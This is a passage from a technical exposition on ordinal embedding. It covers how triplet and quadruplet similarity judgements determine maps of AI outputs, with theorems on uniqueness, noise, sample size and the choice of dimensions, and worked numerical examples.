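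The gap shrinks slowly in many dimensions. Even with ideal spacing it is proportional to n^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many items, which is 4 times as many in two dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. Halving the triplet bound requires shrinking the gap to a quarter, which takes 16 times as many items in two dimensions and about a million times as many in ten.

The true error may be much smaller than these bounds. Ellenberg and Jain (2019), in *Convergence rates for ordinal embedding*, proved that for triplets on a line it is nearly proportional to the gap. If the line has length 1, the error after suitable scaling is less than

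2ε (log₂(1/ε) + 3/2).

Suppose about 500 items cover a metre, so that no point is more than a millimetre from an item. Any map that agrees with all the triplets then places every item within about 2.3 centimetres of its true position. The proof uses Suppes and Winet's halving argument, but replaces each exact midpoint with the first item beyond it. Small errors accumulate with each halving, which is why the error bound contains a logarithm.

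Ellenberg and Jain also showed that we can't do much better on a line. If three items are equally spaced, the middle one is as close to one neighbour as to the other, and almost any movement would break the tie. Items at 1, 2, 4 and 5 include no three that are equally spaced, so each can move by almost a quarter of a unit without changing an answer. Number theorists have constructed much larger sets of this kind with only small gaps, and the positions of items in these sets remain uncertain by nearly as much as the gap.

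Ellenberg and Jain used simulations to study higher dimensions. They placed 10 to 45 points at random in one to five dimensions, recorded every triplet, fitted new maps with a hinge loss and measured the largest displacement. They used 100 random arrangements for each setting and kept the worst of ten fits for each arrangement. Doubling the number of points cut the error by a factor of about four to six, regardless of the number of dimensions. In five dimensions, doubling lowers the proven bound for triplets by only 7 per cent. Ellenberg and Jain call their result "very modest evidence" for the faster rate, because a fitting program may never find the maps that are farthest from the truth but still satisfy all the answers.

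### Separate clusters

Suppose four replies, P, Q, R and S, lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 11. P and Q are businesslike messages, and R and S are limericks. The table shows how the distances change if S moves from 11 to 14.

| Anchor | Order, most similar first | Distances with S at 11 | Distances with S at 14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | Q, R, S | 1, 10, 11 | 1, 10, 14 |
| Q | P, R, S | 1, 9, 10 | 1, 9, 13 |
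| R | S, Q, P | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 9, 10 |
| S | R, Q, P | 1, 10, 11 | 4, 13, 14 |

The order is the same in every row, so all twelve triplets stay the same. They would also stay the same with S anywhere else between 10 and 19. No triplet compares the pair P–Q with the pair R–S, so even a perfect rater's triplets can't show whether the model's limericks vary more than its messages. The limericks could differ as little as the messages do or four times as much. A quadruplet can compare the two pairs, and with S at 14 it would show that the limericks differ more. It would not show by how much, since all the quadruplets would be the same with S at 13.

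On a line, adding items within the clusters doesn't solve the problem. In an example by Ellenberg and Jain, half the items lie between −0.1 and 0.1 and the other half between 0.9 and 1.1. Moving the second half 1,000 units away doesn't change any triplet comparison, however many items each half contains. The uniqueness theorem does not apply because the region is in two pieces.

Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, in two or more dimensions, the region need not be connected and the items need to be dense only in one patch with some extent in every dimension. They state this for any number of dimensions, but their proof requires at least two, and Ellenberg and Jain's example shows that the claim is false on a line.

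The proof locates items outside the dense patch by triangulation. The original theorem fixes the shape of the patch, up to a similarity transformation. Take an item x outside the patch and a point z inside it. If two items in the patch have z as their midpoint and the segment joining them is perpendicular to the line through x and z, they are equally far from x. Any other position for x that agrees with the answers must also be equally far from both items in every such pair, so it must lie on the line through x and z. A second point in the patch, off this line, gives a second line that meets the first only at x. This argument fails if all the items lie on a single line, because there is then no second line.

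The analogy also suggests that this is fragile when clusters are far apart. Suppose the two spots are one unit apart and x is 10 units away. An error of half a degree in the angle between the lines moves the crossing point to about 9 or 11 units. If x is 50 units away, the same error could put the crossing point anywhere from about 35 to 89 units away. The most useful triplets here compare two candidates that are almost equally far from the anchor, and real raters are least reliable on these questions.

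### Collections of AI outputs

A researcher can in principle collect an unlimited number of replies from a model, but more replies will not fill a gap in the space if the model never writes anything that belongs there. Even coarse coverage takes many replies when the space has many dimensions. If replies differ in ten independent qualities, covering every combination of low, medium and high takes 59,049 replies. A collection of a few hundred is therefore far from dense in ten dimensions, and the theorem guarantees little about its map.

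A researcher can look for loose points by fitting the map repeatedly from different starting positions. Ellenberg and Jain did this 50 times with one set of 25 points in two dimensions. The same point tended to move the most, but a different point had the largest displacement of all, which a researcher could easily have missed with only a few repetitions.

AI outputs often form clusters, such as letters and poems, or photographs and cartoons. Under the 2023 theorem, one well-filled cluster is enough to fix the positions of all the other items, provided the rater answers questions that cross between clusters consistently. Ellenberg and Jain doubt that such answers always mean much. If half the items are colours and half are animals, people will reliably say that red is more like blue than like a bird. But any map also has to put the bird at a definite distance from red, say ten times as far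 as blue, and Ellenberg and Jain see no reason to want such a ratio. In two or more dimensions, a perfect rater's answers would eventually fix it, but only through questions such as whether a bird is more like red or more like blue. If people answer these arbitrarily, the distance between the clusters on the map is arbitrary too. It therefore seems wise to trust the layout within a cluster more than the distance between clusters or their relative sizes.

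A thousand replies allow almost 500 million triplet questions, but not all of them need answers. Arias-Castro showed that comparing each item with pairs from a smaller set of landmarks is enough, provided that the landmarks become dense. Terada and von Luxburg (2014), in *Local Ordinal Embedding*, argue that comparisons among near neighbours are also enough in the limit, but according to Arias-Castro their argument relies on an earlier proof that appears to be incomplete.

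The remaining assumptions are harder to meet. Real raters make mistakes, which changes how many answers a researcher needs. The number of dimensions is usually unknown, and if the researcher assumes one too many, a straight row of items can bend into an arc without changing any answer. The theorem also assumes that the rater's judgements come from a Euclidean arrangement.

### Items on a sphere

Engineers often compare AI outputs by cosine similarity, which depends only on angles and so amounts to placing every item on the surface of a sphere of radius 1. The squared distance between two points on this sphere is 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, so ranking items from most to least similar also ranks them from nearest to farthest. Arias-Castro's theorem does not cover this case, because the surface has no thickness and so is not an open region of the space around it.

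*Theoretical Foundations of Ordinal Spherical Multidimensional Scaling* (Coda and Arias-Castro, 2026) proves a corresponding result for the sphere. As the items become dense in some patch of the sphere, a perfect rater's triplets determine their positions up to rotation and reflection, provided that the maps do not collapse to a single point. The triplets also determine the size of the patch, which they cannot do in flat space.

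The angles of an equilateral triangle in a plane are always 60 degrees. On a sphere, they grow with the triangle and reach 90 degrees when each side is a quarter of the sphere's circumference. The comparisons determine which triangles are equilateral and what their angles are, so they also determine how large the triangles are compared with the sphere.

A circle is an exception, because short arcs contain no such triangles. On a circle, the items must fill slightly more than half of the circumference. If they fill only half, with angles from 0 to 180 degrees, halving every angle squeezes them into a quarter of the circle without reversing any answer. On a longer arc, halving the angles reverses some answers. For example, an item at 240 degrees is closer to the item at 0 than an item at 130 degrees is, because it is only 120 degrees away going the short way round. Halving the angles moves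 the two items to 120 and 65 degrees, which reverses their order.

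## How much a finite number of noisy answers determines

When raters make mistakes, a researcher needs more answers, but the mistakes also provide information that perfect answers lack. Raters err most often when two candidates are almost equally far from the anchor, so the error rate on a question indicates how much the two distances differ.

### A rater who errs at random

Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, model such a rater. Let Dᵢⱼ be the squared distance between items i and j in the rater's arrangement. The rater says that i is closer to j than to k with probability

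f(Dᵢⱼ − Dᵢₖ),

where the link function f equals one half at zero and falls as its argument grows. Their main example is the logistic function, f(x) = 1/(1 + eˣ), which is the rule behind STE. The model assumes that the researcher knows f and draws the questions at random, and that the errors are independent of one another.

Suppose four items lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3. The squared distances from item 0 to items 2 and 3 are 4 and 9, and a rater asked which of the two is more like item 0 picks item 2 more than 99 per cent of the time. Items 0 and 2 are equally far from item 1, so a rater asked which is more like item 1 picks each half the time.

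To estimate the arrangement, Jain and colleagues choose the Gram matrix with the lowest average loss on the answers, subject to limits on the size of its entries and on the sum of its eigenvalues. As with GNMDS, the problem is convex, and the limit on the sum favours few dimensions. Their first theorem concerns prediction. With m answers, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected logistic loss on a new question exceeds that of the true arrangement by at most

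8γ √(18 d n log n / m) + γ √(288 log(2/δ) / m),

where the logarithms are natural and γ is the largest squared distance allowed between a point and the centre. The excess loss therefore depends mainly on the ratio of m to dn log n, and four times as many answers cut the bound in half. The constants are too large for planning a study. If γ is 1, bringing the first term down to 0.1 takes about 115,000 times dn log n answers, and a map that gives every answer a 50 per cent chance has a loss of only 0.69. The theorem explains how the number of answers should grow with n and d, but experiments have to supply the multiplier.

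### From answer rates to distances

A map that predicts the answer probabilities well must also have nearly the right differences between squared distances, because the link function is invertible. For example, if a rater picks the nearer candidate 73 per cent of the time, then under a logistic link the squared distances differ by about 1.

These differences directly determine everything about the squared distances except their mean, because adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the differences unchanged. Jain and colleagues proved that the mean can also be calculated from the differences when n is greater than d + 2.

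The four items on the line show how this works. Their six squared distances are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 9, with a mean of 20/6, or 10/3. Subtracting the mean from each of them gives the *centred distance matrix*, which the differences alone determine:

| | Item 0 | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item 0 | 0 | −7/3 | 2/3 | 17/3 |
| Item 1 | −7/3 | 0 | −7/3 | 2/3 |
| Item 2 | 2/3 | −7/3 | 0 | −7/3 |
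| Item 3 | 17/3 | 2/3 | −7/3 | 0 |

A number λ is an *eigenvalue* of this matrix if there is a list of weights, not all zero, such that the weighted sum of each row equals λ times that row's weight. The weights 1, −3, 3 and −1 show that 10/3 is an eigenvalue. The weighted sum of the first row is 7 + 2 − 17/3 = 10/3, which is 10/3 times 1. The weighted sum of the second row is −10, which is 10/3 times −3, and the other two rows follow by symmetry. The four eigenvalues are 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3. The second largest equals the missing mean, and adding it back to every off-diagonal entry restores the squared distances 1, 4 and 9.

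The reason is that these weights cancel the true squared distances. From item 0, for instance, the weighted sum is −3 + 12 − 9 = 0. The weights also add up to zero, so subtracting a constant c from every squared distance between different items changes each row's weighted sum from zero to c times the row's own weight, which makes c an eigenvalue. Such weights must satisfy d + 2 equations, so they always exist when there are more than d + 2 items. Jain and colleagues prove that c is then always the second largest eigenvalue. With only three items, at 0, 1 and 2, the mean squared distance is 2 but the second largest eigenvalue is about −0.73.

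The calculation works only because the arrangement has few dimensions. If every squared distance between the four items were larger by 1, a rater would still give each answer with the same probability, but an arrangement with those distances needs three dimensions. With 1,854 items, it would need 1,853, so a researcher who knows that d is small can rule it out.

The estimated distances therefore approach the true ones as answers accumulate, even if the number of items stays fixed. Error-free answers can't achieve this, because a finite set of items can always move slightly without changing any of the answers. However, the guaranteed rate is slow. The bound on the mean squared error of the centred distances is proportional to √(dn log n / m), so halving the typical error may take 16 times as many answers. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025)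 gives the rate without the square root, which would reduce the factor to 4, but the theorem it cites has the square root.

### Noise as a ruler

The two businesslike messages P and Q are again at 0 and 1 on a line, and the two limericks R and S are at 10 and 11. Moving S to 14 changes none of a perfect rater's answers. Now suppose a rater makes frequent mistakes, following the logistic link with ten units on the line equal to one unit in the link function. Asked whether P is more like R or S, this rater picks R 55 per cent of the time if S is at 11 and 72 per cent if S is at 14. A hundred independent answers to this question would usually be enough to tell the two positions of S apart.

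Independent repeats are hard to get, though. A rater who remembers the question will probably repeat the earlier answer, and if a hundred different people answer it, the split may reflect lasting disagreement between them rather than chance. Very easy questions don't help. If everyone gives the same answer, the researcher learns that the gap is large but not how large. This is reflected in the recovery theorem, whose error bound grows very quickly as the link function flattens. With the logistic link, raising γ by 1 can multiply the bound by more than 160,000.

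The method also depends on assuming the right link function, and nobody knows the link function of a person comparing AI outputs. Suppose the rater's error rate depends on the difference between plain distances, while the researcher assumes squared ones. The researcher will then treat the plain distances 1, 2 and 3 between the four items as squared distances. These squared distances fit a staircase in three dimensions, with each step at right angles to the others. In that arrangement, the end items are only 1.73 times as far apart as neighbours, instead of three times.

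The staircase orders every triplet correctly and predicts how often the rater will give each answer, so testing it on more triplets would not reveal the error. Jain and colleagues therefore require a known link function to recover distances, but their prediction bound holds for any answer probabilities.

As items become dense, the order of the distances between them is enough to determine their shape. Majority answers to repeated questions would reveal that order under any link function that makes people more likely to choose the nearer candidate. With a few hundred items and one answer per question, a map's exact proportions probably depend more on the assumed link function than on that order.

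### Predicting answers and recovering the arrangement

Predicting most answers requires less data and weaker assumptions than recovering an arrangement. Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, proved that a number of triplets proportional to nd is necessary and sufficient for prediction when d is smaller than n. The training questions can come from any distribution, as long as the test questions come from the same one. The result also covers raters whose answers fit no map perfectly; the aim is then to predict almost as well as the best map.

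Their argument rests on counting the patterns of answers that maps can produce. Each answer depends on the sign of a quadratic expression in the map's coordinates. A map of n items in d dimensions has nd coordinates, and a known theorem limits how many combinations of signs a set of such expressions can produce. Once the number of questions is well above nd, maps can produce only a small fraction of the conceivable patterns, so the answers to some questions constrain the answers to others. If dissimilarities must be symmetric but need not fit a map, the required number of questions rises to the order of n², which is still far below the number of possible triplets, of order n³.

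Prediction is easier still when close calls are left out. *Optimal VC Dimension of Contrastive Learning with Margin* (Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and colleagues, 2026) considers only questions where one candidate is more than 1 + α times as far from the anchor as the other. The required number of triplets is then of order n/α² for α below 1, regardless of the number of dimensions. If the farther candidate is always more than 20 per cent farther away, this is 25n times an unknown constant.

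The proof projects an arrangement that satisfies all the triplets with this margin onto a line in a random direction. The longer of two distances is more likely to stay longer, so on average the projected points satisfy at least a fraction 1/2 + α/5 of the triplets. But points on a line cannot be arranged to match random answers to many more than n/α² questions that well. Some patterns of answers therefore cannot be satisfied with this margin in any number of dimensions.

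Accurate prediction of new answers is therefore weak evidence about how the items are arranged. Arvanitakis and colleagues placed items at random in 50 dimensions and fitted maps with 16, 64 and 256 dimensions to their triplets. For a given number of items and triplets, all three predicted new answers about equally well. The best predictor in this setting might not be a map.

Getting every triplet right is much harder. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data*, proved that this takes at least on the order of dn log n error-free answers, however one chooses the questions. Suppose 100 items in a plane already have known positions and a new item arrives. For each pair of old items, the line halfway between them separates the places closer to one from the places closer to the other. These 4,950 lines cut the plane into at least about 12 million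 regions, each with its own ranking of the old items. Finding the right region takes at least 24 yes-or-no answers, since 23 answers can distinguish only about 8 million possibilities. Adding up the answers needed for each item gives the bound.

A researcher who asks questions at random needs far more of them. The new item's region has at least two sides, and the answers determine the full ranking only if the researcher has asked the question that defines each side. In the example, even a 50 per cent chance of success takes about 3,500 of the 4,950 questions. For a whole collection, the researcher would need almost every triplet. But most of those questions compare nearly equal distances, so a map can be accurate without them.

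### The cost for 1,854 photographs

Haghiri and colleagues suggest starting with dn log n or 2dn log n triplets and collecting more if the error is still falling. Using base 2 instead of the natural logarithm raises the number of triplets by 44 per cent. Künstle, von Luxburg and Wichmann (2022), in *Estimating the perceived dimension of psychophysical stimuli using triplet accuracy*, cite the advice as at least 2dn log₂ n. But in their own simulations they used 2, 4 and 8 times dn ln n, and they call their choice of the natural logarithm arbitrary.

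The THINGS photographs are a demanding case. Hebart and colleagues fitted a 66-dimensional model to the odd-one-out judgements. The table shows the result of each formula for 1,854 items in 66 dimensions.

| Quantity | Triplets (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| nd, the scale for predicting most answers | 0.12 |
| dn ln n, the scale in the theorems of Jain and colleagues | 0.92 |
| 2dn log₂ n, the rule of thumb | 2.66 |
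| n², the scale for arbitrary dissimilarities | 3.44 |
| 8dn ln n, the most generous simulations by Künstle and colleagues | 7.37 |
| THINGS training data: 4.10 million judgements, two triplets each | 8.20 |

THINGS is large enough by these standards, with about three times as many triplets as the rule of thumb requires. The comparison is rough, because the two triplets from one judgement are not independent and the 66-dimensional model doesn't use Euclidean distances. Künstle and colleagues also simulated at most 100 items in eight dimensions, so their results may not carry over to a collection this large.

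Crowdsourcing 2.66 million separate triplet answers would be affordable, at about $13,300 if workers earned half a cent per choice, as they did for THINGS. One person answering every three seconds would need about 2,200 hours, more than a working year, so a map of one rater's judgements has to be much smaller. The rule of thumb gives about 4,000 answers for 100 AI replies in three dimensions, which would still take 22 hours if reading three short texts and choosing takes 20 seconds.

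THINGS also shows that predictive accuracy can level off while the fitted model is still changing. An earlier model, fitted to 1.46 million judgements, had 49 dimensions and predicted 64.6 per cent of new choices, where guessing gives 33 per cent. The later model, fitted to a larger dataset, had 66 dimensions and predicted 64.1 per cent. Hebart and colleagues put the noise ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach given how often people disagree, at 68 to 69 per cent for both datasets. The larger dataset did improve predictions of how similar people find two objects from the same category, such as two animals, but such fine distinctions have little effect on overall accuracy on random sets.

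### Landmarks and adaptive questions

Choosing the questions carefully might reduce the cost. One approach uses a few items as *landmarks* and makes them the anchors of all the questions. Ghosh, Chen and Yue (2019), in *Landmark Ordinal Embedding*, need only d + 3 landmarks, which would be 69 in the case of THINGS. Their method has four steps:

- For each landmark, estimate every other item's squared distance from it, up to an unknown constant, using how often each item wins a comparison.
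- Compare the landmarks with one another. The distance from landmark A to landmark B must equal the distance from B to A, which leaves a single unknown constant for all the landmarks together.
- Find that constant from the second largest eigenvalue of the landmarks' centred distance matrix.
- Place the remaining items by triangulation from the landmarks.

The landmark method mainly saves computing time. With 100,000 simulated items in two dimensions, STE and GNMDS took about six times as long to reach a similar accuracy, and the landmark method could also handle a million items. But it uses the answers less efficiently. Ghosh and colleagues prove that on the order of d⁸n log n answers are enough for a bounded error. The factor d⁸ is 256 in two dimensions and about 360 trillion in 66, though they expect a better proof to reduce it considerably. They suggest using the landmark map as a starting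 point for STE, which then refines it with random triplets.

*Revealing the Basis* (Anderton, Pavlu and Aslam, 2018) instead chooses comparisons that find items near the ends of almost perpendicular axes, then places every other item by its position along each axis. This takes on the order of nd log n comparisons for n items in d dimensions. The resulting maps are worse than the best an optimizer could find, but more reliable than the local minima where optimizers often stop.

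*Adaptive* methods choose each question based on earlier answers. Jamieson and Nowak's procedure skips a question if earlier answers already imply its answer, and they conjecture that about dn log n questions are enough. This works only if the rater makes no mistakes, since a single wrong answer can rule out the true arrangement. The crowd kernel's rule, which *Active Ordinal Querying for Tuplewise Similarity Learning* (2019) calls the state of the art, allows for noise and picks the question whose answer is expected to give the most information about the anchor's position.

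Lohaus, Hennig and von Luxburg (2019), in *Uncertainty Estimates for Ordinal Embeddings*, found limited benefit in choosing the most uncertain questions instead of random ones. They took 200 items from a satellite dataset, simulated noisy answers and fitted maps in five dimensions. They started with 2,000 random triplets and repeatedly added the 1,000 questions whose answers were most uncertain, up to a total of 10,000. The resulting maps predicted triplets somewhat better than maps from random questions, but were no better for classifying or grouping the items. An approximation of the crowd kernel's rule was not competitive either. The researchers recommend asking as many random questions as possible.

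This is compatible with Jamieson and Nowak's theorem about random questions, which concerns getting every close comparison right. Doing so matters little for average accuracy or for grouping. Noise further weakens the case for adaptive questions, because the questions that a map leaves most uncertain often involve almost equal distances, and a real rater's answers to those are nearly random. Arias-Castro describes deducing all the other triplets as a more ambitious goal than placing the items consistently.

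### Uncertainty estimates

Lohaus and colleagues were more successful at measuring how far to trust a map. Their *bootstrap* method fits STE to 20 random samples, each containing 40 per cent of the answers. It then rotates and rescales the 20 maps to match one another as closely as possible. The spread of an item's positions across the maps shows how well the answers determine its place.

The same maps give a probability for each triplet. Let r̄ᵢⱼ be the average distance between i and j across the maps, and sᵢⱼ its standard deviation. The estimated probability that i is closer to j than to k is

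Φ((r̄ᵢₖ − r̄ᵢⱼ) / (sᵢₖ + sᵢⱼ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average distances are 3 and 4 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the probability is Φ(1), or 84 per cent. Simply counting the maps that agree with a triplet worked badly, because it ignores how large the differences are.

Their alternative is *Bayesian*. It combines a broad normal distribution over the items' positions, which mainly sets the scale, with the STE probability of the answers. Together these determine how plausible each possible map is, and a sampling algorithm draws 500 maps in proportion to their plausibility. The bootstrap was more cautious than the Bayesian method, perhaps partly because each of its maps uses fewer than half of the answers.

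Lohaus and colleagues call both estimates well calibrated, by which they mean that the estimates respond correctly to noise and data. In simulations with 50 items in two dimensions, the average uncertainty rose with added noise and fell with added answers, as did the map's true error. By about 10 dn log n answers, it was clear from the estimates that there were enough data. Calibration usually has a stricter meaning, that about 84 per cent of the triplets given a probability of 84 per cent are true. Researchers can test this directly by holding back some answers, although noise in those answers will lower the score.

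A program that makes no prediction for triplets with an estimated probability close to 50 per cent makes fewer errors on the rest. For a map of AI outputs, this could mean reporting that two replies are close together only when nearly all the bootstrap maps agree.

But neither method can detect a wrong link function, as Lohaus and colleagues acknowledge. If the rater's errors depend on plain distances and the program uses squared ones, every sample of answers produces a similarly bent row, so the maps closely match one another but have the wrong shape. Refitting the answers with a different link function, such as the crowd kernel's, is a better check. If the two maps predict new answers equally well but have different proportions, the proportions depend on the assumed link function.

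## What happens when the number of dimensions is wrong

Researchers must choose the number of dimensions, d, before running most fitting programs. Künstle and colleagues compare maps of the same hue judgements in one, two and three dimensions. The judgements fit a circle, which needs two dimensions. In one dimension, the program has to break the circle somewhere, and orange ends up far from red. In three dimensions, the circle remains, but the hues also vary along the third dimension by amounts that carry little or no perceptual information.

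### Too many dimensions

Four points can form a regular tetrahedron, a pyramid whose six edges are equally long. You can lengthen or shorten any edge slightly without changing the other five, so the six distances can be put in any order. The four boiler replies therefore fit in three dimensions as long as the rater's answers don't contradict one another. The same holds for n items in n − 1 dimensions.

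Answers contradict each other here when they form a circle. Suppose a rater judges that A is more similar to B than to C, C is more similar to A than to B, and B is more similar to C than to A. Then the distance A–B must be shorter than A–C, A–C shorter than B–C, and B–C shorter than A–B. No map can satisfy all three answers in any number of dimensions. A perfect fit to 100 replies in 99 dimensions shows only that the rater's answers contained no such circle.

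Far fewer dimensions are enough if the questions share a few anchors. *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors* (Chatziafratis and Indyk, 2024) proves that k dimensions always suffice when k landmarks are the anchors and the other items are the candidates. Each item has one coordinate per landmark, which is its rank by distance from that landmark. Each landmark sits far out on the negative side of its own axis, so an item's distance from it depends almost entirely on that coordinate. With five landmarks, a five-dimensional map can therefore fit all the answers even if the person ranked the replies arbitrarily for each landmark.

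If the questions are random, the risk of overfitting depends on how the number of answers compares with the number of coordinates, which is nd for n replies in d dimensions. A three-dimensional map of 100 replies has 300 coordinates, so 4,000 answers constrain it well. A 40-dimensional map has 4,000 coordinates and can probably fit many of the rater's mistakes too. In simulations by Künstle and colleagues, extra dimensions clearly lowered accuracy on held-out answers when the dataset was small but made little difference when it was large.

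### Too few dimensions

Suppose a model writes one plain reply and ten variations on it, such as one in rhyme and one in capital letters. A rater finds every variation more like the plain reply than like any other variation. In two dimensions, at most five variations can have the plain reply as their nearest neighbour. If two variations are both closer to the plain reply than to each other, the lines from the plain reply to them meet at more than 60 degrees, and only five such angles fit around a point. Placing all ten variations evenly on a circle around the plain reply contradicts 20 of the rater's 90 answers. In three dimensions there is room for twelve variations, so all the answers fit.

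The *triplet dimension* is Chatziafratis and Indyk's term for the smallest number of dimensions in which a map can agree with every triplet. They proved that for large collections it can be as high as about half the number of items, which would be about 927 for the 1,854 THINGS photographs.

The proof compares the number of possible sets of answers with the number that maps can produce. A rater could rank the other items by similarity to the first item in (n − 1)! ways. With the first item left out, the rest could be ranked by similarity to the second in (n − 2)! ways, and so on. Multiplying these counts gives roughly n^(n²/2) possible sets of answers. A map of n items in d dimensions has nd coordinates, and the same kind of sign counting that Alon and colleagues used for their prediction bound shows that such maps can produce only about n^(nd) sets of answers. If d is clearly below n/2,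 the maps cannot produce every possible set.

The counts also imply that almost every possible set of answers needs about n/2 dimensions. But in most of these sets, the ranking for one item tells you almost nothing about the ranking for another, which is not how people judge similarity. The bound applies only to maps that get every triplet right, including those that are nearly ties. A researcher might be content with a map in far fewer dimensions that gets most of them right.

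### Accuracy collapse

Even that can be impossible. Placing items at random on a line, without looking at any answers, satisfies half the triplets on average. Arvanitakis, Chatziafratis and Luo (2026), in *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch*, proved that some sets of triplets allow nothing much better unless the map has enough dimensions. For every D of at least 240 and every margin ε above zero, there is a set of triplets such that

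- some map in D dimensions satisfies all of them, and
- no map in cD dimensions or fewer satisfies more than a share 1/2 + ε of them.

The constant c is less than 1 and depends on ε but not on D. The paper calls this drop to the level of guessing *accuracy collapse*.

The proof starts with n items, where D is much smaller than √n, and Dn/240 random triplet questions, each answered by a coin flip. With so few questions, the answers very probably contain no contradictory cycle, so they fit in some number of dimensions. To show that D dimensions are enough, the proof links the anchor in each question to both candidates. These links are sparse enough to divide into at most about D/4 networks without loops, and by an earlier theorem each network needs at most four dimensions.

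The second half of the proof uses the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis. The VC dimension of a family of maps is the size of the largest set of questions for which the maps can produce every combination of answers. For example, maps on a line can produce all four combinations of answers to "Is A more like B or C?" and "Is A more like C or D?" If we add "Is A more like B or D?", two of the eight combinations are circular, so no map can produce them. Alon and colleagues proved that the VC dimension of d-dimensional maps is proportional to nd when d is smaller than n.

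Any map chosen in advance matches about half of the coin flips. A map chosen after seeing the answers can match more of them by fitting chance patterns, but once the number of questions exceeds a certain multiple of nd/ε², a standard theorem of learning theory limits this advantage to ε for all d-dimensional maps at once. Since there are Dn/240 questions, the limit applies whenever d is below a fixed multiple of ε²D. The probability that both parts of the argument hold at once is at least nearly one half, so sets of triplets with both properties must exist.

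Arvanitakis and colleagues call the D-dimensional map the "ground truth", but in this construction it perfectly fits answers decided by coin flips, so it would get only half of any new answers right. The theorem therefore concerns how well a map can fit the answers it was given, not how well it predicts others.

The condition that D be at least 240 also understates how large the collection must be. If the constants that the proof leaves unstated multiply to 1, the limit on d is ε²D/240. For a margin of ten percentage points, D would then have to reach 24,000 before the theorem ruled out even a one-dimensional map. Because D must be small compared with √n, the collection would need hundreds of millions of items or more.

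The paper's simulations are more informative about problems of ordinary size. Arvanitakis and colleagues placed 1,000 points at random on spheres in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, computed the answers to a million triplets, and fitted maps in 2 to 512 dimensions. Accuracy fell close to 50 per cent for the smallest maps and was roughly 72 per cent for maps with about 5 per cent of the true number of dimensions. They say their theory predicts this, but the prediction treats an unknown constant as 1.

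### Computational hardness

Even with the right number of dimensions, finding a good map can be infeasible. Deciding whether a set of triplets fits on a line is already *NP-complete*, which puts it among the many problems for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. When some answers are wrong, the aim is to satisfy as many as possible. Arvanitakis and colleagues proved that, if the unique games conjecture is true, the following two cases are NP-hard to tell apart for every ε above zero:

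- some map satisfies at least a share 1 − ε of the triplets;
- no map, in any number of dimensions, satisfies more than a share 1/2 + ε.

Their proof starts from the problem of finding a ranking that meets as many constraints of the form "u must come before v" as possible. It adds one extra item, S, and turns each constraint into the triplet "S is closer to u than to v". Only the distances from S matter, so every map amounts to a ranking of the other items, and extra dimensions don't help. Other researchers had already shown that, under the conjecture, no efficient algorithm for the ranking problem can guarantee meeting much more than half of the constraints, which is what a random order achieves.

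The *unique games conjecture*, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles where each rule links two variables and the value of one fixes the value of the other. It says that, with enough possible values, it is NP-hard to tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. The conjecture is no longer open, although Arvanitakis and colleagues describe it that way. In October 2026, Fortnow reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI had released a proof, and *What the Machine Invented* (2026) lists a machine-checked version of the full statement in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The hardness result therefore no longer requires assuming the conjecture, but concluding that no fast algorithm exists still requires assuming that P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) calls the biggest open problem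 in mathematics.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some kinds of data are easier. Arvanitakis and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for one-dimensional maps that gets as close as desired to the best possible accuracy, provided the answers cover a fixed share of all possible triplets. In the comparison by Vankadara and colleagues, SOE satisfied nearly all the triplets on every dataset. Still, a researcher whose map fits badly can't be sure that it has too few dimensions, because the program may have missed a better map with the same number of dimensions.

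### Whether human answers resemble the worst cases

The coin-flip construction has no structure, whereas people's answers about one item usually help predict their answers about similar items. If two replies are nearly identical, a rater will rank the other replies by similarity to either one in much the same order. This alone makes the theorem a poor guide to what happens with human data.

Accuracy can fall to nearly 50 per cent only if many triplets are close calls. When none are, even a map on a line can satisfy clearly more than half of them, as the previous section explained. For example, if the farther candidate is always at least 60 per cent farther away than the nearer one, some map on a line gets at least 62 per cent of the triplets right.

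Many of the comparisons in the simulated spheres are close. In 1,024 dimensions, the distances from one random point to two others typically differ by only about 2 per cent. The program received the correct answer every time, but a person would be close to guessing. Those answers would lower the noise ceiling for maps of every dimension.

Structured answers can still need many dimensions. AI replies may differ in dozens of small, unrelated ways, and a pool of raters may attend to more qualities than any single rater does. A two-dimensional map will then probably lose accuracy gradually, as with the ten variations, and can mislead anyone who interprets its layout.

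### Choosing the dimension in practice

The traditional way to choose the number of dimensions in multidimensional scaling is to plot stress against the number of dimensions and look for a "knee" where the curve stops falling steeply. Other researchers have fitted a map with many dimensions and dropped some until the explained variance fell below a threshold, or accepted the first map whose accuracy passed a threshold. Künstle and colleagues object that reading a knee or setting a threshold is subjective, and that these methods ignore chance variation in the answers and in the fitting.

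Accuracy on the answers used for fitting tends to keep rising as dimensions are added, so held-out answers are a better guide. In a simulation with 60 items in three dimensions and 2,947 noisy triplets, accuracy on held-out answers peaked at three. With more noise the peak flattened until it was no longer visible, so Künstle and colleagues added a hypothesis test:

1. Run a ten-part cross-validation ten times, reshuffling the answers each time. This gives 100 accuracies for each number of dimensions.
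2. Subtract the accuracies for d dimensions from those for d + 1, pairing the results from the same split.
3. Test whether the average gain is greater than zero.
4. Choose the smallest d for which adding a dimension brings no significant gain.

An ordinary t-test would be too lenient in step 3, because the 100 maps share most of their data. With k parts and r repetitions, the corrected statistic is

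t = mean gain / (√(1/(rk) + 1/(k − 1)) × standard deviation of the gains).

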